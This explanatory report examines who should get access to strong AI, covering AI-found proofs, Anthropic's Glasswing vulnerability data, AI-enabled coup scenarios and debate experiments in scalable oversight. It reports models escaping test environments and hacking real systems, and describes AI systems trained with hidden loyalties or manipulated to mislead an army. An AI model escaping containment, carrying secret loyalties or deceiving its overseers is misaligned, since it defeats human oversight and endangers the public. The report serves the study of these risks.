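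The other result concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With 100 choices there are more than a million trillion trillion combinations, and each extra choice doubles the number. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method's running time grows exponentially, though each extra choice may multiply it by less than two. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis by finding methods whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

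Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October with no human input. Ten days later, OpenAI released its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, including a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Researchers will have more to do, because many earlier results about which problems are hard assumed that the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, was true.

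Mathematics suits the concentrated strategy unusually well. Proving a theorem is a best-shot task, since only one person or model has to succeed. Others can recognise a correct proof without having the model that found it, and everyone can then use the theorem. However, the companies' own models produced both results, working on problems the companies had presumably chosen. These results don't show what outside mathematicians would have done with the same models, or whether they would have picked more useful problems.

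### Software flaws found and fixed

Project Glasswing comes closer to giving strong AI to selected outsiders. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let approved organisations use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws that attackers could exploit. About 50 partners took part at first. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

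Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, gives the totals for this part of the project from Anthropic's public dashboard on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The AI reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
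| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers published a fix | 629 |
| Anthropic's public ledger lists it as "fixed" | 217 |

Sources disagree about the last two rows. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a company that sells data on software flaws, uses the figure of 217. It adds that between early September and early November, the AI reported 11,813 more possible flaws while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. KIberblick instead uses the figure of 629, which includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. This seems fairer, because a fixed flaw is no longer a danger whether or not the maintainer replied. Even so, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft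 and Cisco have made to their own software, so the project may have done much more good than the public figures show.

Most of the possible flaws have not reached the maintainers, because people have to check them first. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to do this as the bottleneck. Anthropic now offers to send unchecked reports directly to projects that ask for them. This is faster, but it leaves the checking to the maintainers, and Anthropic's description of the service, *OSS Scanner*, acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle.

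The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how much work this can be. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck gives the results for 34 of them: 19 did not describe a security flaw, six described minor flaws, and nine still needed assessment.

Curl may not be typical. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they checked to be real, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. But according to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as serious or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every report looks urgent, maintainers cannot easily tell which flaw to fix first.

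KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of them, and credits this to checking every flaw and showing how to reproduce it before reporting it. These are KIberblick's own figures, and a small search can choose projects with responsive maintainers, but the figures support Anthropic's view that checking is the bottleneck. Finding a flaw is a best-shot task, like finding a proof, but repairing software is closer to a weakest-link task because an attacker may need only one project that has not fixed its flaw. At this stage, paying more people to check and repair flaws would probably improve security more than a model that finds them faster.

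### Producing more and understanding more

Scientists who use AI in their ordinary work report a similar problem. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

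A longer backlog can be useful. A biologist who has time to test five ideas is better off with 20 promising ones to choose from than with only five, as long as she can tell which are best. The survey did not measure whether scientists could pick the best ideas, or whether they understood their subject better than before. Their estimates of time saved also call for some caution. In a trial of an AI assistant, British civil servants reported saving time, but the trial found no firm evidence of higher productivity.

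In theoretical computer science, AI can do much of the later work too, because it can write the proof as well as suggest the idea. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee has therefore introduced experimental rules: an author can submit at most five papers, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

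By November, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 at previous editions. The number might have been higher without the limit of five. Public names give authors a reason not to submit work they cannot defend, but a video is a weaker test of understanding than a conversation, because nobody can interrupt it with a question. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes another response, in which a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and to test the candidate's understanding of them.

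A correct proof settles a question even if its author cannot explain it, but other researchers need to understand why it works before they can adapt the method to a new problem. The simpler proofs that appeared after OpenAI's refutation suggest that researchers can gain this understanding quickly when a result is public and many capable people read it. Those readers had spent years learning the subject. If their successors let AI do most of the work, as the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot did, there may eventually be fewer people who can simplify or explain an AI's proof.

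Many important claims also can't be checked automatically the way a Lean proof can. If an AI system writes an AI company's safety report, no program can confirm that the tests covered the right dangers. Someone at the regulator has to understand the report well enough to notice what is missing, and more reports would make this harder.

### Misuse and the case for restriction

The main reason to restrict a strong model is that some people would use it to do harm. Amodei argues that developers' safeguards and testing largely determine how easily people can use their systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Amodei adds that the same systems are likely to be among the best defences. Restricted release is meant to let people who maintain important software use the model to search that software for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

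The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed makes this argument stronger. By Anthropic's own broader count, more than 4,000 of the flaws it has reported to maintainers are still not fixed. If everyone could use the model without safeguards, attackers could find many of the same flaws while maintainers were still reading their reports. The argument is even stronger in biology, because protecting a population from a new disease takes more than a software update.

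It is unclear how much harm restriction has prevented. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the flaws in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and knows of only two of these that attackers have exploited. Most may have been of little use to attackers, or the software's owners may have fixed them in time. Restriction also gives defenders only a head start, and most of the benefit is lost if maintainers fix few flaws during the months when only approved users have the model.

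Restricting a model's release does not prevent harm the model causes while its own developer is using it. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. To reduce that danger, a company has to limit or monitor its own use of the model, as Anthropic did when it restricted staff access.

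### Fewer people to check, and a growing lead for insiders

Restricting access means that fewer people can check the results. In early November, Anthropic's public ledger covered only 7,349 of the 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since a published description could show attackers where to look, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from examining most of the evidence behind the project's headline number. Most outsiders also cannot run Mythos on the same code to see how often it raises a false alarm. Anthropic chooses who gets access, so a researcher who wants to test its claims may need its permission. The company has given a few outside evaluators access similar to its employees', but they cannot replace a field of independent researchers.

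Another drawback is that insiders may gain a larger advantage. AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, so employees can start benefiting from a model long before the public does. At the extreme, a small group with sole access to the best AI might use it to seize power. Less dramatically, regulators and university researchers could always be studying models that the companies have already replaced.

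A pause on public release can make this worse if research inside the company continues. Delaying the company's own use of a model has the opposite effect. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a frontier-advancing model to improve future models' abilities. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the quality of its alignment work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

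*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the shorter delay to matter more. They estimate that if Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues and the delay happens once. Amodei has also suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the forecasters expect this would postpone full automation by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. The estimates don't contradict Amodei, because a six-week delay can take away much of a company's lead over competitors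 and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

### How long the public waits

For Anthropic's strongest models, the wait between approved users and everyone else has so far been short.

| Date in 2026 | Approved organisations | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | No equivalent |
| June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

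Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public version. About nine weeks later, it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), with tight limits on what users could do, which *Behold Mythos!* calls unprecedented. By September, the company was offering each new version in both public and limited-access forms, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The public therefore no longer had to wait for most uses, but the wait continued for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology.

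The wait could easily grow again. Governments can lengthen it, and Gangwar notes that government directives have already led Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models. The current pause on general release has no fixed end, because it depends on when the misuse classifiers improve. The dates in the table also leave out the time each model spent inside the company before its first release. Outsiders cannot measure that time, and it may be the most important part of how far the public is behind insiders.

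Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a company can restrict an ability to a few users. The best are some months behind the strongest closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a month later it led the open-weight models on an independent index.

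Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But the previous version had scored only 33%, so the public still received a far more capable hacking tool. Unlike Anthropic, Moonshot cannot withdraw the model from people who have already downloaded it.

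Restricting a model therefore gives its approved users an advantage that lasts for months, but probably not for years. That may be long enough to repair the most important software, if maintainers get enough help. Most researchers will eventually have tools as strong as those behind this year's results. But a wait of a few months matters more when AI improves faster. If progress doubled in speed, three-month-old models would be as far behind the newest ones as six-month-old models are now.

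## A small group with sole access to the best AI

People with approved access to the strongest models are a few months ahead of everyone else, which is probably too short a lead to threaten a democracy. A longer lead held by fewer people could threaten one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. This is a serious problem for the concentrated strategy because the people who would most obviously receive its help, such as heads of state and leaders of AI companies, are among those Forethought considers most likely to attempt a coup.

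The argument is about future AI that surpasses the best human experts at political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. It is based on reasoning and history, not experiments.

### From replaced soldiers to a coup

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. AI could remove this limit by replacing them. In one of Forethought's examples, a government facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers, and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody has settled which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, so they could be in place before anyone had thought of a coup.

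AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive whose company uses AI to develop AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, including to a system that the army later buys. Researchers have already trained models with hidden aims, though in 2025 these were basic and easy to detect. Hidden loyalties could become much harder to detect if the auditors' own AI is far weaker than the company's, or if the company doesn't let the auditors see how it trained the model.

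The last part of the argument is that only a few people may have the best AI. Rising costs could force most developers out, automated AI research could put one company far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Within a company, employees may lose access to the models as they become more dangerous, while the chief executive can still demand access.

Forethought combines all of this in a story set in 2030. The US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project, and he gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty, and the military deploys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders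 robots to surround the White House.

Forethought worries about the combination of obedient workers, hidden loyalties and sole access because each makes the others easier to achieve. This makes all three more likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. As an illustration, if each had a 50% chance and they were unrelated, all three would occur together 12.5% of the time. If obedient workers had a 50% chance and raised the chance of each of the other two to 80%, all three would occur together 32% of the time.

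### What better advice contributes

In the Reeves story, robots supply the force, while better knowledge and planning play a separate part. The knowledge and planning matter most here because the concentrated strategy would give leaders forecasts, briefings and strategic advice.

A leader could use such advice to plan the other steps. For example, a head of state could ask how to win political support for obedient military systems, and later whether those systems were loyal enough for a coup. Good advice could also help a leader gain power by mostly legal means. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with sole access to superhuman AI wins landslide elections with targeted messages and takes selected opponents to court. The leader then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign country and claims emergency powers.

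Controlling the advice other people get may be even more useful to a small group. In a third scenario, most of an army consults the same AI system, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Hardly anyone resists, because each person believes the others have accepted the coup.

Some real coups have worked much like this. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar also wrote, notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces can succeed if nobody else intervenes, for example because people are unsure what is happening or think the plotters are popular.

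Advice is much less dangerous without loyal machines or hacking tools, because the leader still needs voters, judges and soldiers to cooperate. The landslide elections are the least convincing part. In experiments, a single open conversation with an AI has changed people's opinions considerably, but eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed them. Forethought itself says it is unclear how far AI will surpass people at strategy and persuasion. Developers also have little feedback for training AI in strategy, so superhuman strategists may arrive later than superhuman hackers.

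The danger also depends on who receives the help. The post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. These estimates come from intuition and a simple model, and their ranges are wide. If they are roughly right, giving a government much stronger AI than its parliament and courts have is more dangerous than giving a company the same advantage.

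### Who should get which abilities

Forethought wants rules on what AI systems may do and technical measures to enforce them. Systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into an AI. No single person could command enough military AI for a coup, and armies would use several suppliers. Auditors would have full access to a model's internal workings and training data to search for hidden loyalties. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that people could check whether anyone had altered the model.

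Forethought also wants several independent institutions to have strong AI, so that no group has sole access to it. How widely an AI ability should be shared depends on the ability.

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking and finding software flaws | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
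| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy, forecasting and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Most tools for better reasoning belong in the last row. If a company kept a strategic tool from the public, Forethought would give trusted outsiders the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If that were impossible, the outsiders should at least see records of how the leaders used it.

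However, sharing a model does not guarantee equal help. A ministry that can run 10,000 copies of a forecasting system for a week will explore far more possibilities than an opposition party that can afford to run only ten. Forethought recognises this problem. A fair arrangement would have to share computing power as well as the model.

A leader who wants to seize power might remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove, such as the terms of a government's contract with its AI supplier. It also expects that many potential plotters would try only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible, but the safeguards offer less protection against a determined leader who already controls the government.

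Safeguards can also move power from one group to another without reducing the danger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that audits for hidden loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but would also prevent a well-meaning company from secretly building in a way to disable its systems if a government misused them. Closer government supervision of AI companies has a similar drawback, because officials can abuse their new powers.

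### Losing influence without a coup

Power could also concentrate more gradually. 80,000 Hours is concerned with the extreme case, in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. It argues that seizures of power, concentrated wealth and interference with people's understanding could reinforce one another.

Governments have a selfish reason to look after citizens, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, states and cultures have reliably served people only because they needed people to take part. If AI can take part instead, most people could lose their influence even if nobody intends it.

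80,000 Hours describes interference with people's understanding as the least studied of the three dangers and illustrates it with a fictional company, Apex, which supplies AI advisers to the council that controls American AI development. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would be disastrous, and the proposal is quietly dropped. When citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, they hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

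In this story, the broad strategy would look like a success if judged only by how many people use AI. Citizens consult their AI advisers about a public decision, but the companies that provide the advice have the most to gain from the merger.

None of this is inevitable. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that competition could give the public steadily better models, and that AI may never become extremely persuasive. It also considers whether concentration could improve safety, because a developer with no competitors would be under less pressure to neglect it. That argument can be self-serving when a developer makes it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. At least one of these leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman, has also expressed concern about a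 small group controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears...*).

Hadshar wrote or co-wrote several of the main works on this subject, so the agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

### Hadshar's case for better-informed citizens

Almost everyone would lose if a few people took control. In her 2026 note, Hadshar argues that if people correctly understood their own interests, they could block several of the ways democracies decline. She takes four such ways from Riedl and colleagues.

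| Route | Examples | Would public understanding block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong party captures the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Often, because the party would struggle to win a majority |
| A populist president overrides other institutions with popular support | Venezuela | Often, for the same reason |
| The executive seizes power while the opposition and institutions are weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Not if the executive is already too strong to resist |
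| Elites collude | Indonesia, Guatemala | Not reliably, because they may not need public support |

The first two answers don't hold if a majority would benefit from concentrated power and knowingly votes for it. Hadshar also expects public understanding to strengthen other institutions, because courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. For example, Congress would be more likely to vote itself more funding if voters saw that a better-funded Congress would protect them.

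Her historical evidence is that leaders who weaken democracy usually try to control information. She cites a finding by Boese and colleagues that freedom of expression and civil society freedoms usually decline first. But she notes that other scholars give a different order. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *How Democracies Die*, describe leaders who first capture the courts and law enforcement, then hamper the opposition, and finally change the rules. Sato and colleagues also find that the separation of powers weakens before the media is attacked. If these scholars are right, leaders often take the first step while the press is still fairly free, so access to information is not enough to stop them.

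The evidence on coups fits her argument better. She cites Singh's view that coups are mainly a matter of coordination, in which each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. A soldier who could quickly find out that most units opposed a coup would have less reason to go along with it.

Hadshar's reply to the exception about an executive too strong to resist is that people who understood their interests should have seen the danger coming and organised against it earlier. This works if the preparations are visible, as when a president dismisses judges. But voters cannot see a hidden loyalty in a military system, and a claim-tracing tool is useless for a test report that a company never published.

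One commenter on a forum post by Lizka Vaintrob feared that a government with the first powerful forecasting tools could use them to stay in power permanently, without deceiving anyone or revealing that the tools existed. Another pointed out that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than designing one that does. That gives defenders an advantage when proposals are public, but not when the other side can hide or disguise what it is doing.

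It would also be unrealistic to expect everyone to understand their interests correctly, and Hadshar does not think this is necessary. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she says she wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have excellent AI, so that the executive is not the only one with it. This is a form of the concentrated strategy, but it helps people whose job is to restrain those in power.

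Public AI tools could help everyone understand politics better than today and still leave the most powerful people even further ahead. Hadshar expects governments and big companies to have more data, keep the best models for themselves, and use their money to run millions of copies.

### When most people rely on a few suppliers

Even wide use of AI can give a few companies a great deal of influence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, writing in GeekWire in 2026, compares AI to a hydroelectric dam. A few owners control the turbines, but anyone can plug into the grid. Similarly, anyone can use a frontier model for about $20 a month, but about half a dozen companies own the models and the data centres that train them.

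The comparison leaves out an important difference, an AI company's ability to influence what its customers believe. Suppose 30 million voters use three companies' assistants in equal numbers, and one company's assistant persuades 2% of its users to switch sides. Those 200,000 people would change the margin by 400,000 votes, or 1.3 percentage points, which could decide a close election. To persuade that many users, though, the assistant would probably need a subject that they often raise themselves.

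People could stay with a company that misled them, because wide use itself makes a tool seem trustworthy. Forethought calls this trust lock-in. A tool that people use to judge what to believe can also affect whether they notice its faults. If someone asks an assistant whether a competitor's is more reliable, the assistant's developer has a commercial reason to make the answer favour its own product.

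Forethought thinks this is perhaps more likely to happen with a mediocre early tool than with one that someone has deliberately slanted and presented as neutral. In earlier work, Finnveden wrote that if public reasoning gets bad enough, people may lack the judgement to switch to something better.

The risk is especially high for tools that decide which claims are misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. As AI does more of the development, computing power will matter more, and irresponsible organisations can buy that too. Careful builders can't solve this by waiting, because some tool will be the first to win trust, and it may then come from a less careful builder.

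Forethought proposes tools that outsiders can audit by inspecting how they work and measuring how they behave. If two reliability trackers rated a politician differently, for example, a journalist could look up which statements each had counted and how it had scored them. Builders who expected such checks would have less reason to mislead. A government that buys an assistant for its citizens could require in the contract that it be open to audit, though Malta has not even published the contract for its own programme.

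Most users will never inspect a tool themselves, so they would still depend on a few auditors. That is safer than depending on the company alone, if the auditors are independent and anyone can repeat their tests. Audits would work better for factual claims than for advice on ethics or long-term strategy, where the auditors may not know the right answer either.

### Wide access also helps attackers

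Wider access makes it more likely that a dangerous person will have the tool. 80,000 Hours lists a lower risk of biological attacks among the possible benefits of concentrated AI. Even tools for better reasoning and cooperation can cause harm. Software that helps citizens coordinate could also help people organise a coup. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* warns that malicious people could use AI to disrupt the public's understanding.

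But defenders need AI too. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) compares them to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them, and auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud. Limiting access could leave many people defenceless if attackers get a similar model elsewhere.

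The case for restricting access is strongest for weapons and hacking. It is much weaker for forecasting and tracing claims, and Forethought thinks sharing strategic abilities widely is unlikely to be catastrophic. But one general model can have all of these abilities. A company can offer the public some and withhold others, as Anthropic does by releasing the same model with and without certain safeguards, but this depends on how well the safeguards work.

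### Four ways to arrange access

| Who has the best AI | What could prevent abuse | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One group | Its own rules and restraint | Nobody else can check its claims or resist a seizure of power |
| Several rival institutions | Each can examine what the others do | They collude or all depend on the same supplier |
| Everyone, through a few companies | Companies can block dangerous requests, and customers can leave | Slanted advice, shared errors and trust lock-in |
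| Everyone, through open tools | Anyone can inspect the tools, and no company can secretly change a downloaded copy | Attackers have them too, and richer users can run more copies |

In the example of the AI company requesting a permit, if only the company and the minister had strong forecasting tools, they could publish the one forecast that favoured the project. Nobody else could show that a slightly different question would have produced a worse result. This arrangement would keep dangerous abilities away from most people, but the public would have to trust the people it needed to check.

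If the regulator, the opposition and the courts had equally strong tools, they could repeat the forecast and look for what the minister had left out. Sharing access among several institutions is probably the best arrangement for abilities too dangerous to publish. But the institutions would need models from more than one supplier, because if they all used the applicant's model, a hidden slant in it could mislead them all. Forethought wants systems from different developers to monitor one another in important settings. That is possible while the leading companies are within a few months of each other, as Cotra judged them to be in June 2026, but rapid automated AI research could put one company far ahead.

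Rivals may also decide to cooperate. nonplus estimates that one of the two most likely routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. In the permit case, that would be an alliance between the minister's government and the applicant. Separate institutions are therefore a better safeguard when some of them gain nothing from the project.

If everyone had access through a few companies, millions of voters could ask an AI whether the safety tests were sound, and some would notice problems that officials had missed. But many would be asking the applicant's assistant. Comparing its answers with those of competitors' assistants would help, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

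With open tools, a newspaper could run a model on its own computers, and the applicant could not change the model's answers the week before parliament voted. The newspaper might still struggle to assess the newest system, because the best open models are some months behind. Openness also would not stop people from choosing bad advice, and a larger choice of assistants would make it easier to find one that always agrees with them. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) speculates that people could settle into self-reinforcing cycles with AI systems that help them keep false beliefs.

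A country can set different access rules for different AI abilities. It could open forecasting and claim-tracing tools to everyone and let several institutions share hacking tools while defenders repair the most important software. Sole access for one group is hard to justify in either case. Leaders could argue for it most convincingly in an emergency, when there is little time to involve others, but Forethought also expects them to face the least scrutiny then.

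## Can AI help people judge AI? Experiments with lay and expert judges

A strong AI system helps an opposition party or a newspaper check a government only if the party's or newspaper's staff can tell when the system is right. That is difficult if they could not have worked out the answer themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of people who have to judge AI-written code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers in scalable oversight try to solve this problem by reducing hard questions to easier ones that people can judge reliably, often with help from another AI.

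AI developers have the same problem when they train models on people's ratings, since raters may reward answers that only sound right. In experiments, AI help has made ordinary people better judges in some cases and worse in others. Researchers have tested experts far less.

### How a debate between two AIs works

The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. A typical experiment has four steps:

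1. Researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and assign one answer to each of two copies of an AI model.
2. Both copies write an opening argument at the same time.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, usually until there have been three rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Each debater is trying to win, so it has a reason to point out the other's errors. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

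Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question it but hears no opponent. This comparison is harsh on consultancy, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, and most real chatbots are right more often than that.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The judge has to decide whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for such aircraft or focused on exploratory research. The first answer is correct. A consultant arguing for the second could describe research programmes at length without mentioning an airline. In a debate, the opponent could bring up Concorde, which carried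 paying passengers, and the other side would have to explain it away. The judge would not need to know about aviation to notice a weak reply.

### Judges who could not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an influential early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Readers with the full text would probably have scored at least 89%, so debate nearly made up for not having read the story.

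Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. After reading a debate, they were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. An organisation could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This suggests that persuasive AI is less dangerous when it faces an equally persuasive opponent.

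However, the task suited debate unusually well. All the evidence was in one short text, and judges knew which quotations they could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that if the quotations had not been checked, a debater could have invented a different story. The judges could also have answered the questions easily if they had been allowed to read the text, whereas a voter who reads an AI company's full safety report may still not understand it. The judges were not a cross-section of the public either, since the researchers trained 30 people and kept the best 21.

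### Judges who already had an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about Covid-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on the disease, and half were sceptical of it. The table shows how often they judged claims correctly before and after hearing from the AI.

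| Judges | With a debate | With one consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The researchers report that debate had its largest advantage, 15.2 points, among people who accepted the consensus. That figure is the difference between their final scores under the two methods. Debate improved scores by about seven points both for them and for sceptics, and the rest of the advantage comes from the consultant lowering the scores of those who accepted the consensus. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, 39.5% of those who accepted the consensus kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. People who usually trust scientific sources may also be quicker to trust an AI that cites them.

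The consultant also left people far too confident. Their confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than always answering 50%. After a debate, the score was 0.231, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

Carro and colleagues ran a newer and larger study with 507 non-expert participants, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final score, 53 correct answers from 92 judges, is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

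Combining several judges' verdicts helped. When the researchers pooled the judges' separate post-debate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the group's answer was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. This fits the jury theorem, which relies on independent judgements.

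AI judges would be cheaper than human judges, but debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Both models started out much more accurate than the human judges, so there were fewer errors for debate to correct.

### When style wins the argument

A debate helps a judge only if the better argument is also the more convincing one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AIs argue over who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, faulty logic, or an early claim meant to influence how the judge interpreted everything after it. The facts of the story stayed the same.

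Across 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers could not establish which tricks worked best. Their result may also overstate the effect of an average trick, because they kept only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

Only 30% of participants who saw a manipulated debate could tell which side had used a trick. Those who could tell sided with it less often (48%) than those who couldn't (63%). Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave only other reasons. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but the gap may instead reflect that better judges were more likely to focus on it.

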